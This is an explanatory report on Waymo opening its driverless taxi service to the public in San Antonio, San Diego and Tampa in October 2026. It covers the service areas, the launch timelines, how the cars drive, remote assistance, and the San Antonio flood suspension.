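# Waymo's October 2026 opening of driverless taxi service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa

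## What did Waymo open on October 14, 2026?

On October 14, 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in San Antonio, Texas; San Diego, California; and Tampa, Florida. Riders in the three cities had previously needed an invitation, but now anyone could download the Waymo app and hail a car. The San Antonio opening also included the city's international airport.

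Waymo announced the opening in *From the road* (2026), a blog post of a few paragraphs. The company wrote that it had welcomed "hundreds of thousands of riders" in the three cities since starting there earlier in the year. Most of the rest of the post consists of endorsements from an airport director and from groups for older and blind people.

That rider count is best read as a loose sign of demand. San Diego and Tampa had admitted their first public riders only six weeks earlier, on September 1. San Antonio had started in February but had no service from April to September. In Houston, Waymo (2026) counted a little over 100,000 riders between February and the opening to everyone there in August. Waymo did not split the new total by city or say whether it counted repeat riders more than once.

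Waymo began in January 2009 as a self-driving car team at Google, formed around Stanford University engineers who had built cars for the driverless races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2005 and 2007. In December 2016 the project became a separate company under Alphabet, Google's parent, and took the name Waymo. In October 2020, in Phoenix, it became the first company to offer the public rides without a safety driver, an employee at the wheel ready to take over. Alphabet still owns Waymo, though outside investors have also put in money. A funding round in February 2026 raised $16 billion and valued Waymo at $126 billion.

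A robotaxi is a car for hire that drives itself with no person at the wheel. Waymo calls its rides "fully autonomous", meaning that the car carries neither a human driver nor a safety operator. "Driverless" and "rider-only" mean the same thing. All three terms still allow for remote help from people Waymo employs in the United States and the Philippines, who give guidance when a car cannot resolve a situation alone. Waymo says they never drive the car.

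Waymo admits the public in stages to its service area, the mapped part of a city where riders can start and end a trip. During invited service, people sign up in the app and wait for Waymo to admit them. Waymo began this stage in San Antonio in February with the post *Ready to Ride* (2026), promising to invite new riders "on a rolling basis". In *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), Waymo reported that tens of thousands of people in each of those cities had already signed up, and told them to watch their email and notifications for their turn. Open service begins when anyone who downloads the app can request a ride.

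On October 14, Waymo moved from invited to open service, ending the waitlist in San Antonio (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo scraps San Antonio waitlist for self-driving robotaxi rides*, 2026). Residents no longer face a wait of unknown length. The change probably matters more to visitors, many of whom would have gone home before an invitation came. A traveler who lands in San Antonio can now install the app at the airport and ride downtown.

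### From request to drop-off

A rider opens the app, which shows the service area on a map, and enters a pickup point and a destination, both of which must be inside the area. The cars run 24 hours a day, every day, according to Waymo's *Service areas*, a help page that predates the San Diego and Tampa launches.

The type of vehicle depends on the city. San Diego has the Ojai, Waymo's newer electric vehicle. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds it, and Times of San Diego (2026) likened it to a smaller minivan. San Antonio's service began in February with Jaguar I-PACE SUVs.

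Passengers may take any seat except the driver's. The car doesn't move until someone presses a "start ride" button. Other buttons lock the doors, call for help or make the car pull over, though they go unused on most trips. During the ride, the steering wheel turns by itself, and a screen shows some of what the car's sensors detect. In FOX 13 News' *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa*, Paula Sofia Gomez, who heads a professional women's association in Tampa Bay, said that her first ride was smooth and that chatting with a friend took her mind off her nerves.

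The cars keep to ordinary streets. KSAT's *Waymo's driverless cars begin limited service in San Antonio for invited riders* (2026) reported that they used no highways or interstates when the invitation-only service began there. San Diego's service also started without freeways. In November 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its US cities after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless freeway operation in that state. A trip across town can therefore take longer than with a human driver who uses the interstate.

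Passengers have no driver to tip at the end of the ride, as Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026) noted. At San Antonio's airport, Waymo drops passengers off at the terminal curb and picks up arriving travelers in the zone where Uber and Lyft cars also wait, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *THE FUTURE IS NOW*.

### The three service areas

Waymo did not give the size of any of the three areas in its October announcement. The figures below date from October 2026, and San Diego has two because its area grew within weeks of the opening.

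| City | Square miles | Residents in the area | Main districts and landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | 59 | 203,000 | Downtown, the River Walk, the Alamo, Pearl, Southtown, King William, Government Hill, Alamo Heights |
| San Diego | About 50 on October 14; 83 after the extension | 554,000 (after the extension) | Logan Heights, Normal Heights, Sunset Cliffs, Pacific Beach; then Clairemont, University City, La Jolla |
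| Tampa | 45 | 173,000 | Hyde Park, Westshore, Water Street, the Channel District, Ybor City |

San Antonio's service area is 59 square miles, close to the figures local reporters gave in February, when KSAT put it at more than 60 and Axios at roughly 60. Waymo's *Where you can go*, as the page stood in June, describes the territory in a caption as running from North Central to King William and gives no square mileage. KSAT described it as running from North Star Mall in the north down to the fairgrounds and the Frost Bank Center, the city's basketball arena. The area also includes several small municipalities that San Antonio surrounds, including Olmos Park, Terrell Hills and Castle Hills.

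FOX 13 News reported that Tampa's service area was "nearly 50 square miles" at the September launch, which is a high estimate if the correct figure is 45 square miles. The area covers places that draw crowds, including Raymond James Stadium, Amalie Arena, Steinbrenner Field and the Florida Aquarium. It does not reach St. Petersburg, across the bay in Pinellas County, though Waymo is testing there and hopes to expand into the city.

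Before the launch, Times of San Diego put the San Diego zone at about 40 square miles. KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026) gave about 50 on the day invited service began, stretching from Logan Heights to Pacific Beach and from Sunset Cliffs to Normal Heights. That was still the area on October 14. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Waymo announced on October 27 that it would extend several of its service areas over the following week. San Diego's now runs north through Clairemont and University City to La Jolla. Before the extension, a rider could go to Pacific Beach but not to La Jolla, the next neighborhood up the coast.

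The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reported that the service area grew by about 80%, from 50 square miles to approximately 90. The measured area was slightly smaller, at 83 square miles. If the 80% growth figure is accurate, the area would have started at about 46 square miles, which is between the figures in the two early reports. So 83 square miles is a fair figure for San Diego in November but much too large for the day of the opening.

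The extension also made the three service areas less alike. San Diego's now has about 6,700 residents per square mile, compared with roughly 3,800 in Tampa's and 3,400 in San Antonio's, and is home to about three in five of the 930,000 people living in the three areas. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles that week across San Diego, Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando and the San Francisco Bay Area, but none in San Antonio or Tampa.

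### What the announcement left out

Waymo gave no fleet size for any of the three cities. In February, company spokesman Chris Bonelli told Axios that San Antonio would start with "dozens" of Jaguars and grow to "hundreds" over time, but there is no comparable estimate for San Diego or Tampa. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) counted about 300 Ojais in the whole commercial fleet around the end of August, when the vehicle was carrying the public in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo planned to have thousands by the end of the year, but few were available for a new city in September.

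It is not entirely clear which cars Tampa got. AutoTechInsight listed Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego as the next cities for the Ojai and did not mention Tampa. But Waymo's chief marketing officer, Suzanne Philion, named Tampa among the cities receiving "our newest vehicle platform".

The missing fleet size matters because the value of opening the service to anyone depends on how many cars are available. A waiting list keeps demand in line with the supply of cars. Once the list is gone, riders in a city with too few cars wait longer for a ride, or pay more if fares rise with demand. Without a fleet size or published waiting times, nobody outside the company can tell how much service the three cities received.

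The announcement also included no prices. Bonelli said in February that San Antonio fares would be "comparable" to those of Uber and Lyft, but he gave no specific rates.

Waymo's announcement mentions only San Antonio's airport. Waymo has said that it intends to serve Tampa International Airport but has not begun. Times of San Diego reported before the launch that riders there would have no airport access at first, and the October post announced no change. Waymo also did not mention the months when San Antonio had no service, so someone who read only the announcement would assume that the cars had been running there since February.

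### Where the opening fits in Waymo's national service

The three cities raised the number of US metropolitan areas where Waymo offers open service from ten to thirteen. Waymo also served the public in Denver and Las Vegas, for a total of fifteen, but service there began in September and was still admitting riders from waiting lists. In Austin and Atlanta, people can hail a Waymo car only through Uber's app, and in Nashville they can use either Waymo's app or Lyft's.

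In October 2026 Waymo's service areas together covered about 1,890 square miles and 11.3 million residents, up from 218 square miles and 1.65 million residents in February 2024. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, including San Diego's extension, made up about a tenth of the area and a twelfth of the residents. Phoenix's service area, at 353 square miles, was nearly twice the size of the three combined.

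Waymo had 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026, the latest figure available, up from about 3,000 in March. The figure for paid trips was 500,000 a week in both months. Waymo paused freeway service in May, when San Antonio was already without cars, so ridership may have stayed flat while the fleet grew by more than a quarter. It is at least as likely that the June trip figure repeats an old one. Based on the March figures, which cover the same period, each car made about 24 paid trips a day. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week without a person at the wheel, or eight miles per paid trip, including empty driving between passengers.

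By the fall, Waymo's cars had driven a total of 270 million autonomous miles, up from 200 million in June. In February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track to provide more than one million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Cohen, 2026), which is twice the June figure.

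## How did the three cities get from test drives to open service?

Waymo takes each city through the same stages. It maps the streets, then lets its cars drive themselves with a trained specialist at the wheel. Next it removes the specialist and carries its own employees, then admits members of the public by invitation, and finally drops the waiting list. San Antonio took about 17 months from first test drives to open service, including a suspension of about five months. In San Diego and Tampa, open service began 98 days after Waymo announced driverless trips for employees.

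### What each stage tests

Waymo's Chris Bonelli told KSAT that the company prepares for a new city by first making a detailed 3D map, which records features such as turn-only lanes, complex intersections and changes in the speed limit.

The cars then drive themselves around the city with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo explained in *Safe, Routine, Ready*, a post about five new cities including San Antonio, that it compares the car's driving with "a proven baseline" and looks for anything peculiar to the city. It adjusts the software where necessary and checks the changes in simulation and on real roads. Waymo wrote that these peculiarities were "becoming fewer with every city", which would help to explain why later cities move faster.

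Removing the specialist is the step that matters most for safety. Waymo wrote in June 2026 that its system goes through a formal safety review before deployment on public roads, and linked to a paper setting out the acceptance criteria. That is the closest Waymo comes to stating a pass mark for any stage. Its announcements for the three cities included no test mileage, baseline score or review result, so outsiders can't tell how easily the system passed in each one.

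Waymo employees are the first passengers in the driverless cars. The company doesn't say exactly what it tests on these trips, but presumably they show how well the whole service, including pickups, drop-offs and calls for remote help, works when nobody in the car can take over. Employees are also more forgiving than customers. Before the public rides, Waymo also works with local first responders so they know how to deal with the cars.

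Invitation-only service mostly tests operations. In February Waymo wrote that it was staggering invitations "to ensure a seamless experience" while it scaled up. The company can slow its invitations if cars or customer support fall short. Waymo did not name a fleet size or waiting time that a city must reach before service opens to everyone.

Waymo keeps testing after a city opens, because new types of road and new vehicles go through their own stages. When Dallas opened in August, Waymo described driverless freeway testing there as "the final step before offering these routes to public riders". In July, Waymo had only just begun running its new Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars autonomously, with specialists on board.

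### Three timelines

| Stage | San Antonio | San Diego | Tampa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driving with a specialist | From May 2025 | Under way before July 2026 | Under way before July 2026 |
| Driverless trips for employees | From November 2025 | Announced July 8, 2026 | Announced July 8, 2026 |
| Invited service | February 24, 2026; stopped in April, back by September 17 | September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |
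| Open service | October 14, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |

San Antonio's first test drives were part of a "road trip" through several cities, according to CultureMap San Antonio. Before the driverless trips began, the San Antonio Report wrote that they would cover downtown and the surrounding areas, including the airport. Waymo employees had about three months of rides before the first invitations went out.

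Waymo then repeated much of the sequence in San Antonio. On April 20, floodwater carried an empty car into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026), and Waymo stopped carrying passengers. GovTech reported that the cars still on the road had specialists in them again. By mid-September, the fleet had been driving autonomously without customers for a few weeks (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). Waymo resumed carrying passengers on September 17 (Karlis, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers after flood waters swept away*, 2026). Riders still had to join a waiting list, which Waymo dropped less than four weeks later.

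The early dates for San Diego and Tampa are less clear, because Waymo wrote on September 1 only that it had been preparing "for months". On July 8, Waymo announced that cars in both cities, and in Denver and Las Vegas, would "soon" drive without a specialist. The employee stage in San Diego and Tampa therefore lasted less than eight weeks, a little over half as long as in San Antonio.

San Diego also needed California's approval. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that a late decision by a state agency was holding up Waymo's expansion. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported the final approval on August 21, eleven days before the first invited riders could use the service. Tampa did not need California's approval but started on the same day. Either the approval made little difference to the schedule, or Waymo held Tampa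 back to launch the cities together.

### What "open to the public" meant in September

Six weeks before San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone, some news outlets reported that they already had. The service that started on September 1 was for invited riders, but Holt (2026) covered it under the headline *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* went further, stating "Now anyone can hail a ride" just after reporting that Waymo would let people in gradually.

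Other reports were clearer about who could ride at first. Prentzel (2026) wrote in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that the first rides would go to "select riders" with the app, and that Waymo would add others on a rolling basis. Fox Business' *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* also said that opening to all users would come later.

Waymo's wording makes it easy to confuse invited service with open service. It uses "public riders" for passengers who are not employees, even if they need an invitation. In February, Waymo described the start of invited service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando as the first time it had "opened to the public in multiple cities simultaneously". In the same post, it used "opening our service to everyone" for the later stage. Readers of Waymo's announcements can recognize open service by the word "everyone"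 or "anyone".

### Why was the wait so short in San Diego and Tampa?

| City | First invited riders | Open service | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego and Tampa | September 1 | October 14 | 43 |
| Dallas | February 24 | August 4 | 161 |
| Houston | February 24 | August 20 | 177 |
| San Antonio | February 24 | October 14 | 232 |

San Antonio's figure is misleading because it includes about 150 days when passenger service was stopped. Excluding those days, invited service there lasted roughly 82 days, nearly twice as long as in San Diego and Tampa but only about half as long as in Dallas.

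Waymo did not say why San Diego and Tampa moved so quickly. One possible reason is practice, which would also fit Nashville, a city that started after the Texas cities. Waymo admitted its first invited riders there in April and opened to everyone on June 25, 8 to 12 weeks later. But practice gained in one city should help the others too, and Nashville opened well before Dallas and Houston, which had started at least five weeks earlier, so something else must have held those two back.

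Weather is an obvious possible explanation. In May, Waymo suspended all its service in Texas after severe storms, according to FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*. The suspension was probably short. Later that month, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) cited a company statement that rides had resumed in every city where Waymo had paused them. The statement was wrong about San Antonio but may well have been right about Dallas and Houston. Waymo might also have wanted to see its flood fixes work in more storms before opening service to everyone. However, FOX 4 listed Nashville among the places where cars had reportedly driven into floodwater, and Nashville opened the following month.

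The summer's soccer World Cup may also have mattered. Houston had more than a million visitors for it, by Waymo's count, and a waiting list would have protected a small fleet from a sudden rush. Waymo opened to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August, after the tournament.

By the fall Waymo also had a commercial reason to hurry. It was only halfway to its target of one million rides a week, according to its last published figure. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Keeping willing customers on a waiting list costs money whenever cars already on the road in their city sit idle.

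Waymo may now need less time and fewer cars before it opens a city to everyone. On September 18, 26 days before the San Antonio service opened, CultureMap San Antonio described the local fleet as "a few dozen cars". Unless many more cars arrived in between, Waymo did not wait for the "hundreds" that Bonelli had promised in February.

Company-wide changes alone may not explain the October opening. Denver began invited service on the same day as San Diego and Tampa, but Waymo left it out of the opening without giving a reason. A difference in vehicles is unlikely to be the cause, since Electrek reported that Denver and San Diego were both getting the Zeekr-built car.

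Snow is a more likely reason. Denver often has its first snow in October, while San Diego and Tampa have essentially none. Quartz reported that Waymo had designed the Ojai's driving system with snowier roads in mind and had trained it in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. Even so, a first winter with paying passengers is a good reason to control how many people depend on the service. Denver had also been slow to reach the driverless stage, taking ten months from Waymo's arrival, according to *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026).

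### Did the three cities really have "hundreds of thousands of riders"?

Waymo's claim on October 14 implies at least 200,000 riders across the three cities, which looks high compared with Dallas and Houston. Waymo counted nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas over 161 days, or about 930 a day, and Houston averaged about 570 a day. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa had a combined total of about 168 days of service for invited riders. At Dallas's rate, they would have had about 156,000 riders, and at Houston's, about 95,000.

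The number of cars gives another check. Waymo's national average in March was about 24 paid rides per car per day. At that rate, one car would complete about 1,000 rides in the 43 days that San Diego and Tampa had invited service. If San Antonio had 40 cars, one reading of "a few dozen", they could have provided about 80,000 rides in the city's 82 days of service.

To reach 200,000 rides, San Diego and Tampa would then have to provide another 120,000, which is possible with about 120 cars between them, all working at the national rate from the first day. But many people ride more than once, so 200,000 different riders would have taken more than 200,000 rides. If they averaged two trips each, San Diego and Tampa would have needed about 320 cars, or about 520 at three trips each.

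Nobody outside Waymo can check these numbers directly without local fleet sizes, but the numbers look large compared with the roughly 300 Ojais that AutoTechInsight counted nationwide shortly before the September launch. Tampa could have received older Jaguars instead, which Waymo had in much greater numbers. Still, few new services run at the national average from their first day, especially while the company limits who can ride.

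The claim is easier to believe if Waymo counted every passenger on every trip. Two friends who rode to a hockey game and back would then count as four riders, and 100,000 trips with two people in each would be enough to make the claim true. San Antonio's 40 cars could have made most of those trips. Waymo may instead have counted everyone it had admitted to the service, whether or not they took a ride. It described riders in Dallas and Houston as "welcomed" from its "interest list", and it used "welcomed" again in October.

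If 200,000 different people had ridden, they would equal more than a fifth of the 930,000 residents of the three service areas, even counting the neighborhoods added in San Diego after the opening. Some riders live elsewhere, but that is a very high share for a service that still required an invitation. The total more likely includes repeat trips, or people who had access but never rode.

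## How does a Waymo car drive without a person at the wheel?

A Waymo car's sensors measure its surroundings many times a second. Each time, software locates the car on a map, identifies other road users, predicts their movements and chooses a path. A separate program checks that path before the car follows it. When a situation is unclear, the car can also request advice from remote Waymo staff.

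An unprotected left turn uses every step. The car has a green light but no green arrow, so it has to cross the path of oncoming traffic that has the right of way. Suppose an oncoming SUV is 260 feet from the intersection and moving at 35 miles an hour. A pedestrian is walking toward the crosswalk on the street the car will turn into.

### Sensors and the map

Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture of the scene. It gives the distance to the SUV and the pedestrian, even in the dark. Cameras show that the light is green with no arrow, which lidar cannot do because it does not record color. Radar uses radio waves to track the SUV's speed, even through rain and fog that would obscure a camera's view. Microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Waymo (2024) put the range of its newest set of sensors at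 up to 500 meters, about a third of a mile.

Satellite positioning can be wrong by several feet, enough to confuse one lane with the next. The car finds its position more precisely by matching the curbs, lane markings and other fixed features its sensors detect against Waymo's detailed map. In the left turn, the map shows where the turn lane, stop line and crosswalk are. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", a starting assumption that the sensors can correct. For example, a temporary stop sign may not be on the map, so the car has to detect it.

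### Prediction, planning and checking

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the fullest account of the main software, a large AI model called the Waymo Foundation Model. The model has three parts. The first combines the camera, lidar and radar data and identifies the objects around the car. The second is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, which relates images to words and helps with unusual scenes. The third, the "world decoder", takes the output of the other two, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

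The vision-language model is too slow to control the car in real time, so it only provides hints. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead. Although the lanes may be clear, the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The model would add little to an ordinary left turn, but much more if a police officer were directing traffic by hand.

Predicting what road users will do is hard because they react to one another. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke compared the problem to language, with a small movement as a word and a whole trajectory as a sentence. The model can generate the movements of several road users together, so that each one depends on what the others do, as in a conversation.

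At 35 miles an hour, the SUV will reach the intersection in about five seconds unless its driver slows down. If the Waymo needs four seconds to clear the SUV's lane, it has one second to spare. But it would have to stop in the SUV's path if the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk, so waiting is the better choice. Once the SUV has passed and the pedestrian has crossed, the next oncoming car might be 600 feet away, or nearly 12 seconds at the same speed, which leaves plenty of time to turn.

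The separate safety system checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The system should block a turn that cuts too close in front of the SUV. Waymo doesn't say whether the car then takes its next-best path or brakes. The company calls this system independent, but it also uses AI, so it could make some of the same mistakes as the main model.

If the path passes, the car starts to turn and the cycle begins again with new sensor readings. The car can change its plan partway through the turn if an oncoming driver speeds up.

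Some competitors, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, are developing simpler "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Tesla's robotaxis, which also operate in Tampa, use cameras but not lidar (Gomez, 2026, *Driverless cars have touched down in Tampa. Here's what to know*). Waymo also trains the parts of its model together, but along the way the model produces an explicit description of objects and lanes for the safety system to check.

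Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Waymo did not publish a comparison to support this claim. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favor a company with Waymo's long head start.

### Training and simulation

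Waymo's full-size "teacher" models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

That works only if the simulated traffic responds to the car. In a replay of a recorded left turn, the SUV would keep its recorded speed even if the Waymo pulled out in front of it. In a closed-loop simulation, the SUV can brake or swerve, so Waymo can find out whether an earlier turn would have been safe.

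Another AI model, the Critic, looks for poor driving on real roads and in simulation. If it flags an abrupt stop halfway through a left turn, for example, Waymo can generate better versions of the turn and train the Driver on them. The company then tests the changes in simulation and puts them through its safety review before sending them to the fleet.

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a new source of simulated scenes, the Waymo World Model. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a change, such as different weather, in words. For example, they could rerun the left turn at night with a faster SUV. The model can also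 convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

The main advantage of simulation is that Waymo can create events its cars rarely or never meet, from a tornado to an elephant in the road. But a scene can look realistic and still misrepresent how a car skids or how a pedestrian reacts. The Decoder noted that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Simulating a hazard also doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it. Waymo's examples in February included a flooded cul-de-sac, and two months later floodwater carried off one of its cars in San Antonio.

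The Driver, the simulator and the Critic are all built from the same Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as a strength because progress on the shared model improves all three. They could also share the same weaknesses. If the model underestimates a hazard, the simulator may leave it out and the Critic may fail to flag it. The main protections are human review and real driving, which exposes the system to situations that nobody thought to simulate.

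After the mapping and test drives in a new city, Waymo adjusts its existing Driver to local conditions rather than building a new one. For example, a left turn in downtown San Diego may cross trolley tracks, which San Antonio doesn't have. New hardware also needs its own testing, although Waymo says experience from older vehicles greatly reduces the miles required.

This preparation began long before the quick openings in San Diego and Tampa. SanDiegoVille (2025) reported that Waymo began supervised tests in San Diego in early 2025, roughly a year and a half before the first invited riders. In Tampa, Waymo (2025) announced the arrival of its first cars on November 20, a little over nine months before invited service began.

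### Which cars serve which city?

| | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Driver | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | Probably 6 | 6 |
| Passengers | Up to 4 | Up to 4 |
| Cost of self-driving hardware | No comparable figure | Target of under $20,000 |
| City | San Antonio | San Diego and probably Tampa |

The fifth-generation camera and lidar counts and the cost target come from Electrek. Electrek also reported that the newer system has fewer radars, but its figure of a 42% cut in sensors is correct only if both systems have six radars.

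The Ojai needs fewer cameras because each one records more detail. Waymo (2026) wrote that the cameras have a resolution of 17 megapixels, and that more cameras would be needed to cover the same view if each had only 5 or 8 megapixels. The company has also benefited from falling lidar and radar prices. Built-in cleaning systems keep the sensors clear of rain, dirt and ice.

The $20,000 target covers the self-driving hardware, so the whole car costs more. Waymo adds its equipment to the Zeekr-built vehicle at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, which it is expanding toward a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year. The Ojai has a lower floor and a higher ceiling than the Jaguar, but it carries no more passengers.

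The car model is clearest for San Diego. ABC 10News, KGTV's news service, reported before the launch that Waymo's cars there would be Ojais "at least for now". Waymo had earlier planned to use Jaguars there too and listed both vehicles in its application to California regulators, so Jaguars could still join the fleet.

Waymo most likely still used Jaguars in San Antonio when it opened the service there to everyone. In late August, a Waymo help page described the Jaguar as the standard vehicle and listed the Ojai only in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, "with more cities to come". When Waymo announced a silver version of the Ojai in October, it named San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas as the first cities to get it.

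Tampa probably has Ojais, perhaps alongside some Jaguars. Waymo prepared the city with Jaguars, but WIOD's *Waymo Expanding Self-Driving Taxi Program To Tampa* (2025) reported that Waymo planned to bring in the sixth-generation Driver later. Waymo's September launch post also listed Tampa among the places getting the "next-generation driver". The Ojai was probably the only vehicle carrying the public with that system, since the Hyundai IONIQ 5 still needed specialists on board in July.

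NBC Palm Springs (2026) put Waymo's national fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in early September. The Ojais in service around then made up less than a tenth of that.

### What can remote assistance do?

A Waymo car contacts a remote assistance agent when a situation is ambiguous and a person's judgment might help. If a stalled truck blocks the street, for example, the agent can assess the scene and suggest a path around the truck. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensor data and can delay or reject it. Other requests are much simpler, such as checking whether the car is clean.

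In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's global head of operations, wrote that the company's remote agents respond to individual requests and don't monitor cars continuously. They can't take over the steering. The closest they come is when a car has stopped in a lane on a high-speed road. A US-based agent can then use a tool to prompt the car to move a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. At the time, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

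That tool belongs to the Event Response Team, a senior group that works only in the United States. Its members also deal with crashes, speak to police and passengers, and arrange towing. Staff in the Philippines handle simpler requests, though their advice can still affect where a car goes.

About 70 agents were on duty at any given time in February, working from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Roughly half were in the United States. The fleet had 3,000 cars, so there was about one agent for every 43 cars.

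Waymo refused to tell Markey how often its cars request help, calling the figure a trade secret. But with 70 agents on duty around the clock, it had 11,760 hours of agent time a week for about 400,000 rides. Even if every agent was always busy, that is an average of less than two minutes of help per ride. So agents can't have been guiding most cars throughout their trips, though some rides may have needed a lot of help and others none.

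Help normally arrives within seconds, according to McNamara, and the car stays in control while it waits. The car usually resolves the question before an agent answers. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over. If one center goes down, the others take over its work.

This arrangement is weaker when many cars need help at once. In a protest to California regulators, the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys, warned that stopped Waymos could block streets or tracks. According to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), it cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. Traffic lights had gone dark, and cars sent agents so many confirmation requests that some got their answers late and held up traffic. Regulators later asked Waymo for more detail on how it would protect riders during major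 disruptions. Waymo described its response teams and its plans for communicating with riders, and the regulators approved its safety plan.

### The dispute in Washington

Waymo's overseas staff became a political issue in early February 2026, when its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some agents worked in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that this created safety and security risks. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, made a similar complaint and asked for an investigation in a letter to the transportation secretary (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026).

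In its public reply, *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo wrote that its service "does not rely on remote drivers" and that all agents must have driver's licenses and pass checks on their driving and criminal records. A signal typically took 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a US center, and 250 milliseconds for a center abroad. McNamara added that agents in the Philippines hold local licenses and receive training in US road rules. He also cited a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, which found that the program followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance.

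Markey was not satisfied, and on March 31 his office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the results of his investigation into seven companies. Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, and none of the seven would disclose how often their cars received help.

Markey also criticized the longer signal delay from the Philippines. Research that Markey cited found that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous. Delay matters less for Waymo because its agents don't drive, the car handles emergency braking itself, and an extra tenth of a second is small compared with the time an agent takes to review a request.

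Markey's strongest evidence was a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo says the car can reject bad advice, which is most convincing when the car's own sensors detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path, and much less so when the car has asked about something it could not work out alone. Markey did not establish where the agent was or whether the agent had a US license, so the case doesn't show that overseas staff are more likely to make such mistakes.

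Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argued that the car and its remote agent should be judged on whether they are safe enough together. Waymo's crash record helps with that judgment, because it covers cars that had access to remote help and includes any crashes that an agent's bad advice caused. It can't show how well the arrangement will work if each agent has more cars to help. The fleet grew by about a third between February and September, and Waymo has not published a newer figure for the number of agents on duty.

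## Why did San Antonio go without the service from April to September 2026?

Waymo stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio after floodwater swept one of its empty cars into a creek on April 20, 2026. The company immediately restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather, and by mid-May it seemed about to restart. Then several of its cars got stuck in floods in Atlanta despite the restrictions. Waymo did not resume service in San Antonio until September 17, with updated software.

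### What happened on April 20?

WMMO (2026) reported that San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain that Monday, more than it usually gets in all of April. Some parts of the city got over 6 inches in 24 hours, according to the San Antonio Current. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported two flash flood warnings in the area and at least one swift-water rescue.

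Waymo described the accident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway.

Waymo did not name the road or say how deep the water was. According to Sundeen, the flooded lane was near Salado Creek. The National Weather Service warns that a foot of moving water can carry away most cars, and two feet can carry away most SUVs. Waymo's cars in San Antonio were Jaguar SUVs, so the water was probably at least a foot deep and perhaps closer to two.

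The car stayed in the creek until Friday. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reported that park police let Waymo onto the creekside trail near Pletz Park and that the recovery took most of the day. Waymo thanked the city's first responders, though the fire department said it had not been involved.

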